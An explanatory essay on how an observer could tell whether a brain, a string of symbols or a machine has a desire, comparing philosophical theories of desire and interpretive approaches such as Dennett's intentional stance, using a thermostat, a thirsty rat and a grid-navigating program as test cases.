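# How to tell whether a brain, a string of symbols or a machine has a desire

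## What a desire is, and what each theory tells an observer to look for

A desire is the state someone is in when they want something, such as a drink of water, news of an old friend, or an end to the rain. Philosophers use the word more broadly than everyday English does, to cover mild wants as well as cravings, and most treat "want" as a synonym. People constantly use desires to explain and predict one another's behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows both facts will expect him not to go.

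People in this example can see what Jay does, and with the right equipment they could look at his brain, but they don't see his desire. The same is true of an animal or a machine, though it is less clear that either has desires. Whether a pattern of movement or an arrangement of parts counts as a desire depends on what a desire is, and philosophers have half a dozen competing accounts of that.

Four cases show how the theories differ. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. When the room cools, a metal strip bends, closes a circuit and starts the heating. A slip of paper has "I want water" printed on it. A rat that hasn't drunk for a day is heading for a dish where it found water yesterday. A computer program moves a marker square by square across a grid towards a particular square, and finds a way round if someone puts a wall in its path. The thermostat and the program both keep producing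 the same outcome, the slip has the words for a desire, and the rat has a dry mouth and, most people would say, is thirsty.

### Content, attitude and direction of fit

Every desire is for something, and philosophers call the state of affairs that would satisfy it the desire's content. Everyday speech leaves this content vague. "Nora wants tea" doesn't specify whether owning a cup of tea would satisfy her or only drinking one, or whether it has to be soon, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that there is a fact about these things. The same holds for an owl that wants a vole. Some philosophers think that animals simply want things, such as voles and water, with no grasp of states of affairs. Even so, an observer can check whether the thirsty rat settles down once the dish is within reach or only once it has drunk.

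The same content can come with different attitudes. A person can believe that their salary will go up, hope that it will, or imagine it. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) describes how functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, used to picture this with boxes. The sentence "my salary will go up" may sit in a belief box or a hope box, and a box is the hope box because of the effect its contents have on everything else. The grid program stores the coordinates of one square, which gives it something like a content, but stored coordinates could equally well mark a square to avoid. The words on the slip of paper name an attitude, wanting, but the paper would behave no differently if the verb were "fear".

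On the usual account, desires differ from beliefs in their direction of fit: a belief should match the world, whereas the world should match a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man has bought the wrong thing, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has written the wrong thing.

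Michael Smith turned this picture into something closer to a test. When a subject is shown that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to go away, while a desire that *p* tends to stay and to move the subject to make *p* true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, admire the formulation but give cases that it gets wrong. Nicole remains sure that God exists, though she grants that the evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start to lose. Smith's test wrongly classifies Nicole's belief as a desire and Sue's desire as a belief. The obvious repair, requiring that the subject accept the evidence against *p*, makes the definition of belief circular, because accepting that *p* is false means believing that it is false.

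This problem weakens direction of fit more as a definition than as a rule of thumb. An observer who has other grounds for saying what a rat has noticed can still check whether it keeps looking for water after finding the dish empty. The more practical worry is that even simple devices have states with both directions of fit. In a thermostat, the strip bends to match the room, while the dial setting stays fixed and the heating makes the room match it. Most people would hesitate to conclude that the thermostat has a belief and a desire. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, denies that desires are states the world has to match. On that view, a desire represents an option as valuable, correctly or incorrectly, and the world has to match the intention that results from the decision.

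### What a desire is not

Several other states look like desires from outside. A goal representation is an internal state that represents an outcome, whether or not the system wants that outcome. A rat might picture being caught by the cat as vividly as it pictures drinking, but want only to drink. Behaviour can also serve a goal that nothing inside the animal represents. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) notes that drinking, resting and not being eaten by a tiger all contribute to reproduction, though an organism need not represent any of them as goals. Spurrett also distinguishes desires from preferences, which are internal states that represent the expected value of an option. Some insects plausibly have preferences, which require less of an organism than desires do.

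An intention controls an action while the action is under way, breaking it into smaller steps and correcting for what has happened so far. Pineda-Oliva argues that this is why nobody can hold two incompatible intentions at once, though people commonly have incompatible desires. Habits are more rigid than desires. Pineda-Oliva has had a habit since childhood of pacing up and down when answering the phone, and the ringing always sets off the same pacing, whereas a desire to visit Canada can show itself in many ways, depending on the circumstances. An observer who suspects a habit can therefore change the circumstances and see whether the same movement occurs.

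A need also differs from a desire. A rose bush needs water, and people need exercise that they do not want. Hunter disagrees in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, arguing that to want something simply is to lack it while needing it, and that what a thing needs depends on what makes for a good thing of its kind. A rusting gear wants oil and a dry geranium wants water, in the sense in which an old house is in want of repair. On this view a thermostat with a flat battery presumably wants a battery, but that is not what people mean when they ask whether a thermostat wants anything. Hunter has some sympathy for the thought that "want" has more than one sense, and the four cases concern the psychological one. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, distinguishes need from desire: the body has to keep its energy in balance, and hunger, a desire to eat that derives from no other desire, is a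 psychological state that serves this end. The rat's thirst would be related to its lack of water in the same way.

Finally, a reward signal is a momentary event in a brain or a program that makes whatever led up to it more likely next time. A desire can last for years, through sleep and anaesthesia. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) compares a lasting desire to the wiring between a switch and a light bulb, which is there whether or not the light is on, and compares the reward signal to the light.

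### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the simplest and most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This version is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, which Pineda-Oliva quotes, adds beliefs. Someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to do the things that "would tend to bring it about" in a world where everything they believe is true.

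Because of the clause about beliefs, an observer should vary what the rat knows about where the water is. If the observer moves the dish while the rat is watching, the rat should go to the new place. If the observer moves it behind the rat's back, the rat should go to the old place and find nothing. Both results are equally good evidence that the rat wants water, since in both cases it does what would get it water if it were right about where the water is. Pineda-Oliva widens "beliefs" to include perceptions and memories, so a dog can have desires without having beliefs in any demanding sense. And because a disposition can exist without being acted on, the theory allows that people still have desires when they are asleep, and that they can want a mango but not enough to go to the shop.

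Some critics of the theory say that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves then make them serve that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining desires in terms of their biological function, since causing double faults is not the function of a belief about double faults. Warren Quinn's Radioman example is harder to dismiss. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no further purpose, such as hearing music or news. Quinn found it absurd to think that this state gives Radioman a reason to turn on radios, and many philosophers have concluded that he doesn't want to turn them on.

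Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does want to turn on radios. People sometimes follow the flight of a bird just for the sake of it, and nobody doubts that they want to. Suppose Radioman had instead acquired a drive to be in noisy places, so that in a quiet room he turned on a radio, opened a window onto the traffic or started to sing. Most of us would readily say that he wanted noise. If Radioman protests that he detests radios, he is like an addict who hates taking the drug but still wants it, and wishes he didn't. The noise example is persuasive largely because Radioman uses different means to reach the same end, which an observer can also check. It does less to answer Quinn's complaint, which was about reasons rather than flexibility.

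The opposite objection is that desire does not require any disposition to act. People seem to want things that no action could achieve, such as never having been born, or that a committee should decide in their favour regardless of what they do. Galen Strawson gave an extreme example in 1994 with the Weather Watchers, an imaginary race of intelligent creatures "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they hope for sun, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave.

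A defender of the action-based theory will say that the Weather Watchers would act if they could, and that this is enough to give them a disposition to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks this makes the notion of a disposition too broad to be useful. By the same reasoning, Milligan would now have a disposition to create universes, since he would create them if he turned into a suitable god. Strawson says that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of chemicals with the composition of a human body would have a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. This restriction does not exclude paralysed people, because they are already agents and can try to move.

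The strength of the Weather Watchers example depends on whether one can conceive of them as having desires. Pineda-Oliva finds a related case very doubtful, in which Romeo is so depressed that he has lost every disposition to act but still wants Juliet to do well. One could say that the Weather Watchers like sunshine without saying that they desire it. But if Strawson is right, watching a system's behavior can never show that it has no desires, and an observer of the Weather Watchers would have only their internal workings as evidence.

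### Desire as a matter of feeling

On Strawson's alternative, to want something is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased on believing that it has happened and displeased on believing that it has not. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, keeps the link with pleasure but replaces belief with imagination, because of cases like Charlotte's. Charlotte would love to watch a game of bossaball again, and part of the appeal is not knowing whether she ever will. Once she believes that she will get the chance, or that she won't, she loses interest. She has a desire, but neither belief would give her the feeling Strawson requires. For Smithies, to desire that *p* is to feel pleasure in what one imagines when imagining that *p*, or displeasure when imagining the opposite, or to be disposed to have such feelings. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined, so someone whose toes tingle pleasantly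 whenever they think of rain does not thereby want rain.

On this theory, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, since the thought of a radio coming on stirs no feeling in him, but the Weather Watchers do have desires. Smithies also borrows an example from David Lewis of a madman whose pain feels like anyone else's but has different effects. When his hand is over a flame, he feels what we would feel, but because his brain is wired differently, he keeps it there. According to Smithies, he wants the pain to stop, although anyone going by his behaviour would conclude the opposite.

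The theory faces objections. Bob, in an example of Fred Feldman's, trudges a long way in the heat to buy beer and takes no pleasure in the trudging, even in thought. Smithies accepts that Bob does not want to walk and wants only the beer. Other philosophers object that pleasure normally comes from getting what one wanted, and that an effect cannot be the same thing as its cause. For an animal to have desires, the theory requires that it can imagine how things might be, which an experimenter could at least try to test. On this theory, a creature that enjoys water only while drinking has likes and dislikes but no desires. Whether a machine has desires depends on whether it can feel. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, splits this into two problems, whether a system is conscious and what else a state would need in order to feel good or bad. Carruthers, who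 also builds pleasure into desire, allows that pleasure can be unconscious, so on his view an observer of a brain has more evidence to use.

### Desire as seeing the good, and as attention

An older idea, perhaps Socrates's, is that to want something is to think it good. Lewis argued that treating the strength of a desire as a degree of belief in goodness leads to contradictions in standard decision theory, where rational people revise their beliefs and desires in different ways. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this problem by treating desire as an appearance of goodness rather than a belief in it. For example, someone can believe that a dental appointment is good even though it doesn't seem good to them. A closely related theory replaces "good" with "what ought to be".

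Rats are a problem for this family of views because they seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Pineda-Oliva adds that desires usually end when people believe they have got what they wanted, whereas a good thing still seems good. An employee who has spoken to the boss about a raise no longer wants to do so, but still thinks it was a good idea. Someone who keeps coming back for chocolate is no exception, on Pineda-Oliva's account, because a love of chocolate is a tendency to form new desires for it. An observer can therefore give a system what it seems to want and see whether it stops pursuing it. This test is not decisive, because a thermostat also stops calling for heat once the room reaches the set temperature.

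According to T. M. Scanlon, when people strongly desire something, the thought of it keeps coming back to them in a favourable light, and their attention goes insistently to whatever seems to count in its favour. He offers this as one way of having a desire, not as a complete theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this kind of attention may be too narrow. For example, if Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will also pay attention to any news of the game, good or bad. This wider kind of attention is easier for an observer to use, because it shows in what a creature looks at and what information it seeks out.

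### Desire as treating an outcome as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, asked what underlies the familiar effects of desire. He concluded that it is a learning system, which in mammals uses dopamine. On this theory, to want an outcome for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the technical sense of something that triggers a certain kind of learning. For example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back in sync with a more experienced partner, and she smiles. If the smile triggers a learning signal in his brain that makes him more likely to step that way again, then he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as her approval.

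An observer who accepts this theory should watch what happens after the outcome. If a rat reaches water by turning left, the observer should see whether it then turns left more often. The theory does not require movement or feeling. In principle, a thing could want sunny days without being glad of them or doing anything to bring them about, provided that its representations of sunny days drove its learning in the right way. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more down-to-earth objection. Schroeder holds that the body wants a steady level of blood sugar and the like for its own sake, so a hungry child reaching for a roll wants the roll only as a means. Matthen's account of hunger, as a desire to eat that derives from nothing else, fits the child better.

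Pober also places desire in the learning system, but identifies it with the reward the system expects. The system compares this expectation with the reward it is receiving and learns from the difference. Pober's reason is a problem with the view that desire depends on what turns out to be rewarding. Suppose Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them, but tries some to be polite and loves them. On that view, she would seem to have wanted frog legs all along. Expectation also has the advantage of being closer to what makes people act.

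### Counting the signs together

Each of these theories takes one familiar effect of desire and makes it the essence. Holistic theories refuse to choose. A system has a desire if it shows enough of the typical features, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives eight, with a warning that the list could be longer:

1. A creature that wants something will do what it believes is likely to bring it about.
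2. It takes pleasure in its seeming to have come about, and displeasure in its seeming not to have.
3. It tends to believe that the thing is good.
4. It attends to reasons for having it.
5. Creatures tend to want what is good.
6. They tend to want what they need to survive and reproduce.
7. They normally want pleasure and are averse to pain.
8. Information about whether the thing has come about tends to catch their attention.

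Features 5 to 7 concern a creature's desires as a whole, so nobody can check them by looking at one episode. Reward-based learning is not on the list, although a holist could add it. Holists mostly accept that the number of features required is vague. Relying on several features gives them some protection against misleading signs. For example, a parent's wish for a child's welfare produces less action when the parent is sleepy or in low spirits, but it would be silly to conclude that the parent wants it less.

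Holism comes in two forms, which reflect a wider disagreement about what it is to have any belief or desire. On the functionalist form, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles on the list. This is a kind of representationalism, the view that having a desire requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. On the other form, interpretationism, a desire belongs to the organism as a whole, and exists because the organism's behaviour makes it reasonable to interpret it as having that desire. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Shea's *Representation and Agency* draws the same contrast between agency as a matter of patterns in behaviour and agency as a matter of real internal representations. Only the behavioural approach guarantees coherence,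 because behaviour must form a coherent pattern before anyone can infer goals from it. Representationalists therefore have to examine a system's internal states, whereas interpretationists can in principle rely on behaviour alone.

The table below applies the theories to the four cases. The slip gets the same answer under every theory, because none of them treats having the words as a sign of wanting. The theories disagree most about the program, partly because "a program that goes to a square" doesn't specify how it came to do so. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward guides trial and error, count as agents, and that systems trained by supervised learning do not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs are good for. A plain yes or no in the table follows from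 the theory and the description of the case alone. For example, without observing a thermostat, someone who accepts Smithies's theory and believes that a thermostat feels nothing can conclude that it has no desires, while someone who accepts the simplest action-based theory must conclude that it has one. An "if" marks something that an observer would have to find out.

| Theory | Thermostat | Slip of paper | Thirsty rat | Grid program |
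|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based, simplest version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Action-based, Stalnaker's version | Only if the bend of the strip counts as a belief | No | Yes, if its route depends on where it takes the water to be | Yes, if its map of the grid counts as a set of beliefs |
| Pleasure-based, Smithies's version | No | No | Yes, if it can imagine drinking and enjoys what it imagines | Only if it can imagine and feel pleasure |
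| Good-based | No | No | Only if water can appear good to a rat | Only if a stored value counts as an appearance of goodness |
| Attention-based | No | No | Yes, if its attention keeps returning to what favours drinking | Only if it has something like attention to reasons |
| Reward-based | No | No | Yes, if its representation of drinking drives its learning | No if a programmer wrote its rules by hand; possibly if it learns from reward |
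| Holistic | No | No | Yes, if enough of the eight features turn up | Unclear: perhaps features 1 and 8, and little else |

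## Explaining behaviour by desires: the intentional stance and other interpretive approaches

Interpretationists still have to say how an observer should interpret a creature's behaviour, and how good the interpretation must be before the desires it attributes count as real. Dennett began by asking how to beat a computer at chess.

### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the effects of a typed move through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables, and people mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics and works through the program's instructions, assuming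 that every part does its job. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to do this. That leaves the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
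4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do it.

Suppose a player leaves a knight where the computer can take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook a few moves later. The computer has information about the position and the rules, and it ought to want checkmate and to avoid losing pieces for nothing, so the player predicts that it will leave the knight alone. The prediction can fail because the program may not look far enough ahead, in which case the player lowers their estimate of the program's ability and adjusts their predictions. Often no single move is best, but the intentional stance still narrows the options, since only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are reasonable.

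Steps 2 and 3 need rules about what a system ought to believe and want. For beliefs, Dennett starts with every truth that the system has had a chance to learn and that matters to its interests. People in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of spectacles to trousers there, but they don't because it doesn't matter to them. For desires, the observer starts with those that need no further reason, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these things. False beliefs and harmful desires are possible, but each needs a special explanation, such as that someone lied to the believer.

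The same procedure works for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go to the cheese without having studied mice in mazes. However, the mouse's behaviour alone is never evidence for a desire. If it walked up to the cat, it might want to die, or it might not have noticed the cat. Dennett accepts that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other in this way. He bases them on what the creature needs to survive, the regularities of its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

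Speech lets an observer attribute much more specific desires. No amount of silent behaviour would show that a customer wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. Dennett warns that words can also be more exact than the desire they express. If a waiter asked how many baked beans you wanted, you would have to name a number, though you had never wanted any particular number.

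### When prediction is enough

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it works to treat the chess computer as if it had beliefs and desires, and he thought it misguided to worry whether it really had them. *True Believers* makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that it has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation includes that belief. The same goes for desires.

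The intentional stance seems to let us attribute desires to far too many things. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it thought it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often gives us predictions we could not practically get any other way.

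But then whether something has desires seems to depend on how little the observer knows. Robert Nozick raised this problem with a story about Martians who can predict every movement of our bodies particle by particle. We would be as simple to them as a thermostat is to a good engineer, so perhaps to them we would have no beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the phone. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance would work is a matter of fact, even though observers can choose whether to adopt it.

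According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, sending the colour of each dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with a few dots out of place, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. As more dots are out of place, the list of exceptions grows, until sending the rule no longer saves any bits.

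Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knew only the rule for cells could predict the grid perfectly, but would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could work out the likely next move in their head, but would sometimes be wrong. Dennett thinks desires are patterns like the chess game. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how real this makes them and proposes a stricter criterion, that a physical system clearly has a pattern only if a short computer program is enough to interpret the system as having it. Bayesian versions of the intentional stance also quantify how well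 goals explain behaviour.

Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that there is sometimes no fact about what a person wants. Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of Ella that predicts most of what she does, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat it as an exception, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett says that as long as both do equally well in the long run, nothing further settles which of them is right about what she wants. A close look at her brain might have revealed the decision in advance, but anyone who used that information would no longer be taking the intentional stance. Many people will find it hard to believe that there is no fact about whether someone wanted to die, and this is one reason to want evidence from inside the head.

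### Davidson, Lewis and McCarthy

Donald Davidson made language central to interpretation. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), the interpreter doesn't understand the speaker's language or know the speaker's beliefs in detail, and so has to work out the meanings and beliefs together. As an example of the evidence, Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a system that produced the words "es regnet" when it was raining. The words might mean that it is raining, or they might mean that it is sunny and the speaker has made a mistake. Davidson's interpreter chooses by a principle of charity, looking for the reading on which the speaker is consistent, mostly right about the world and in favour of good things, all by the interpreter's own standards. A single sentence fits too many interpretations, so the interpreter has to consider the whole language. Byrne contrasts this with Dennett's interpreter,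 who interprets as people ordinarily do, only more carefully, and can take account of sweating or reddening ears.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines a man called Karl and supposes that we know every physical fact about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each particle in his body is doing, his whole history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. The task is to "solve for the rest", which means finding Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis is not offering a method that anyone could use. He wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he lists six constraints:

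- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
- **Rationalisation:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
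- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether he or we put them into words.

Charity and rationalisation matter most for desires. Lewis uses decision theory to make rationalisation precise. Of the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values he places on the possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely he thinks that outcome is. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. He values staying dry at 10, getting wet at 0 and carrying the umbrella at −2, and he thinks the chance of rain is one half. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 − 2 = 8, and leaving it has one of 5, so taking it is rational. But the sums are the same if Karl values getting wet at 10 and staying dry at 0, and is certain that umbrellas pour water on whoever carries them. Charity rules out this second interpretation, because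 nothing in Karl's life has given him reason to believe that about umbrellas.

Lewis thinks that Davidson's approach relies too much on language. He would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour, of which speech is only one part, and then work out what his words mean. He is also less willing than Dennett to accept conflicting interpretations. He allows that several imperfect ones may each strike a different compromise between the constraints, which is roughly Ella's situation. But if two interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly and still disagreed about what Karl wants, he would conclude that we had missed a constraint.

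John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, required much less of a system before ascribing mental qualities to it. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about its state. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy doubts that a system with beliefs must also have goals. He suspects that Dennett demands a complete set of attitudes to win over behaviourists, and compares this to starting the number system at 2 to convince people who doubt that numbers make sense. On this scale, he places a thermostat at level 1, or perhaps 2. McCarthy adds that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, so it is unreasonable to expect them to give a definite answer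 in every conceivable case.

### A mouse, a talking machine and a thermostat

Dennett, Lewis and McCarthy could all easily ascribe desires to the mouse. Dennett can predict its behaviour from its desires, Lewis's first step doesn't require language, and McCarthy can ascribe only as many attitudes as the behaviour requires. Davidson's method cannot be applied, because a mouse has no sentences to interpret.

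A talking machine gives Davidson's interpreter more evidence, provided that the interpreter can see what it says in which circumstances. The interpreter could start to work out what "es regnet" means if the machine printed it whenever it rained, but would have much less evidence if the machine only ever responded to other text. Lewis would want to know whether everything else the machine does fits the desires it professes. On McCarthy's view, a machine that answers questions might have beliefs without wanting anything, so even a long and sensible conversation would not settle whether it has desires. Dennett would ask how much of the machine's behaviour we could predict by attributing the professed desires to it, and philosophers disagree about how today's chatbots would do by that measure.

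The views differ most on the thermostat. It has no language for Davidson to interpret, and Lewis takes his constraints from a common-sense theory of persons, hardly any of which applies to it. McCarthy points out that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express by saying what it believes and wants, even though someone repairing it would not talk that way. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but says they are barely about anything, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment.

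Now suppose an engineer gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December will be cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, so it becomes clearer that its states are about heat and that room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world.

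### The unity condition

Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of this but thought that Dennett should not have extended it to thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should explain behaviour by desires when chemistry offers deeper and more exact explanations. He answers that a desire brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those episodes. This gives us a reason to mention the desire besides our frequent ignorance of the chemistry or our freedom to look at things however we like. Bennett's unity condition allows us to attribute a desire only when it unifies behaviour in this way.

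An observer should therefore ask whether one mechanism already explains everything the desire was supposed to explain. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but a desire for food adds nothing to the explanation, because only one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement are involved. Attributing the desire is justified only if the animal makes different movements in different situations, and all that unites them is that the animal can do something to get food in those situations and the movements are ways of getting it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett requires only that the situation resemble, as far as the animal can tell, one in which food is available, as when an animal snaps at a bit of bark that looks like a fly.

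The thermostat fails this test. Its strip bends and closes the circuit whether the room is cold because of the weather or because someone left a window open. Saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees therefore groups together exactly the same episodes as saying that the strip bends. A heating system that could shut the window, order fuel or wake the caretaker, depending on what was wrong, would do much better.

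The grid program, which finds its way round walls to a particular square, is harder to classify. Its moves differ from one layout to the next, but they all lead to that square. A programmer might object that a single mechanism, the program, produces them all, but if the program's rule is to take whichever step shortens the remaining route to the square, then the goal is already part of the rule. The unity condition is easiest to apply when we can describe the mechanism without mentioning what it achieves, as we can with the metal strip.

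Bennett also uses the condition to decide what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To tell which, an observer needs cases in which the companions could use the information in another way, such as by keeping still. If the monkey calls in those cases too, only the first desire explains all the calls.

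Bennett and McCarthy need not disagree about how a thermostat works. McCarthy thinks a householder who has never seen the strip can usefully say that the thermostat believes the room is warm enough, while Bennett would say that this reflects the householder's ignorance. Bennett grants that unity comes in degrees, but he thinks some things have none. His condition is more useful than McCarthy's minimal ascriptions for finding out whether a system has a desire, because it can show that a system does not have one.

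### Irrational people

Another objection to the intentional stance is that it treats people as more rational than they are. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. If people always believed and wanted what they ought to, Stich would have to suspect that the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents, or that he is trying to cheat. Instead, he assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums. Desires raise the same problem. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he still wants the chocolate bar at the checkout. Brown, who collects spiders and dislikes hot weather, spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one more. He wants that spider, though it would be odd to say that he ought to.

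One reply is that natural selection makes evolved creatures more or less rational. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill will be wrong about many foods, but its caution may help it live longer. A better reply is that the observer only starts by assuming ideal rationality. Dennett says one should revise this ideal downward as circumstances require, and elsewhere he grants that people also rely on experience of how others tend to go wrong. Stich prefers this reply but would do without the ideal. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, and since we make slips in arithmetic too, we have no trouble understanding the boy. Lewis's version of charity is similar, since it allows for errors we would have made in Karl's place.

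Stich's standard is less helpful for studying systems very unlike humans, and he says himself that it does not cover the exotic and the insane. Dennett's standard at least offers a starting point on another planet, where an observer could work out what the inhabitants need to survive. But Stich doubts that it gives definite answers even for a frog. He asks whether the frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past or only that there is food over there, and whether it should want to have as many offspring as possible.

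### Does it matter what is inside?

On a pure form of interpretationism, a system that behaves in the right way has desires, whatever produces its behaviour. Stich illustrates this with two robots from Dennett's writings. Ruth works internally like a woman called Mary, while Sally runs a quite different program that leads to the same actions. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well, so on this view all three have them. Dennett expects such versatile systems to be complicated inside, but he treats this as a discovery about them, not as part of what having a desire means.

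Some versions of interpretationism also set conditions on a subject's internal states. Byrne notes that an interpretationist could let the interpreter know about any internal facts that would rule out beliefs and desires. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, goes further by identifying attitudes with physical states and classifying those states by the role they usually play in creatures of the same kind. He compares them to the states of a Texas Instruments 58C calculator, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. A faulty 58C in that state still has that number in the register, even if the fault prevents the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that is normally a desire for fame in people, although nobody would guess this from facts about Karl alone.

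Two imaginary machines raise problems for the pure form of the interpretive approach. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike, both in fact and in any other circumstances, yet differ in whether they are intelligent because they process information differently. He imagines a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its side sounds like an ordinary person. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It might keep bringing the conversation back to football, like a person who wanted to talk about it. Block's example is about intelligence, but most people would also be reluctant to say that the machine wants anything.

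The best reply is that nobody could build such a lookup table. Suppose a person makes only ten remarks in an hour, choosing each from only 1,000 possibilities. The table would have to cover 10^30 different conversations. Dennett similarly argues that small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply the internal complexity it needs, so a compact brain that copes must use principles far more efficient than a list. Someone who has talked sensibly with a real system for an hour therefore has good grounds for thinking that it is not a lookup table. However, this does not save pure interpretationism, because a theory of what it is to have a desire must also give the right answer about merely possible machines. Its defenders can either accept that the table has desires or add a condition on how a system works internally.

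The other machine is Christopher Peacocke's, which Byrne discusses. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical human would do given each possible history and present stimulus, so the body behaves just like a person. Peacocke says the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". Byrne finds this debatable. He thinks the computer's location is a distraction, because our opinion should not change if someone shrank the computer and put it in the skull. If Peacocke is right about the case, the interpreter can take the list into account.

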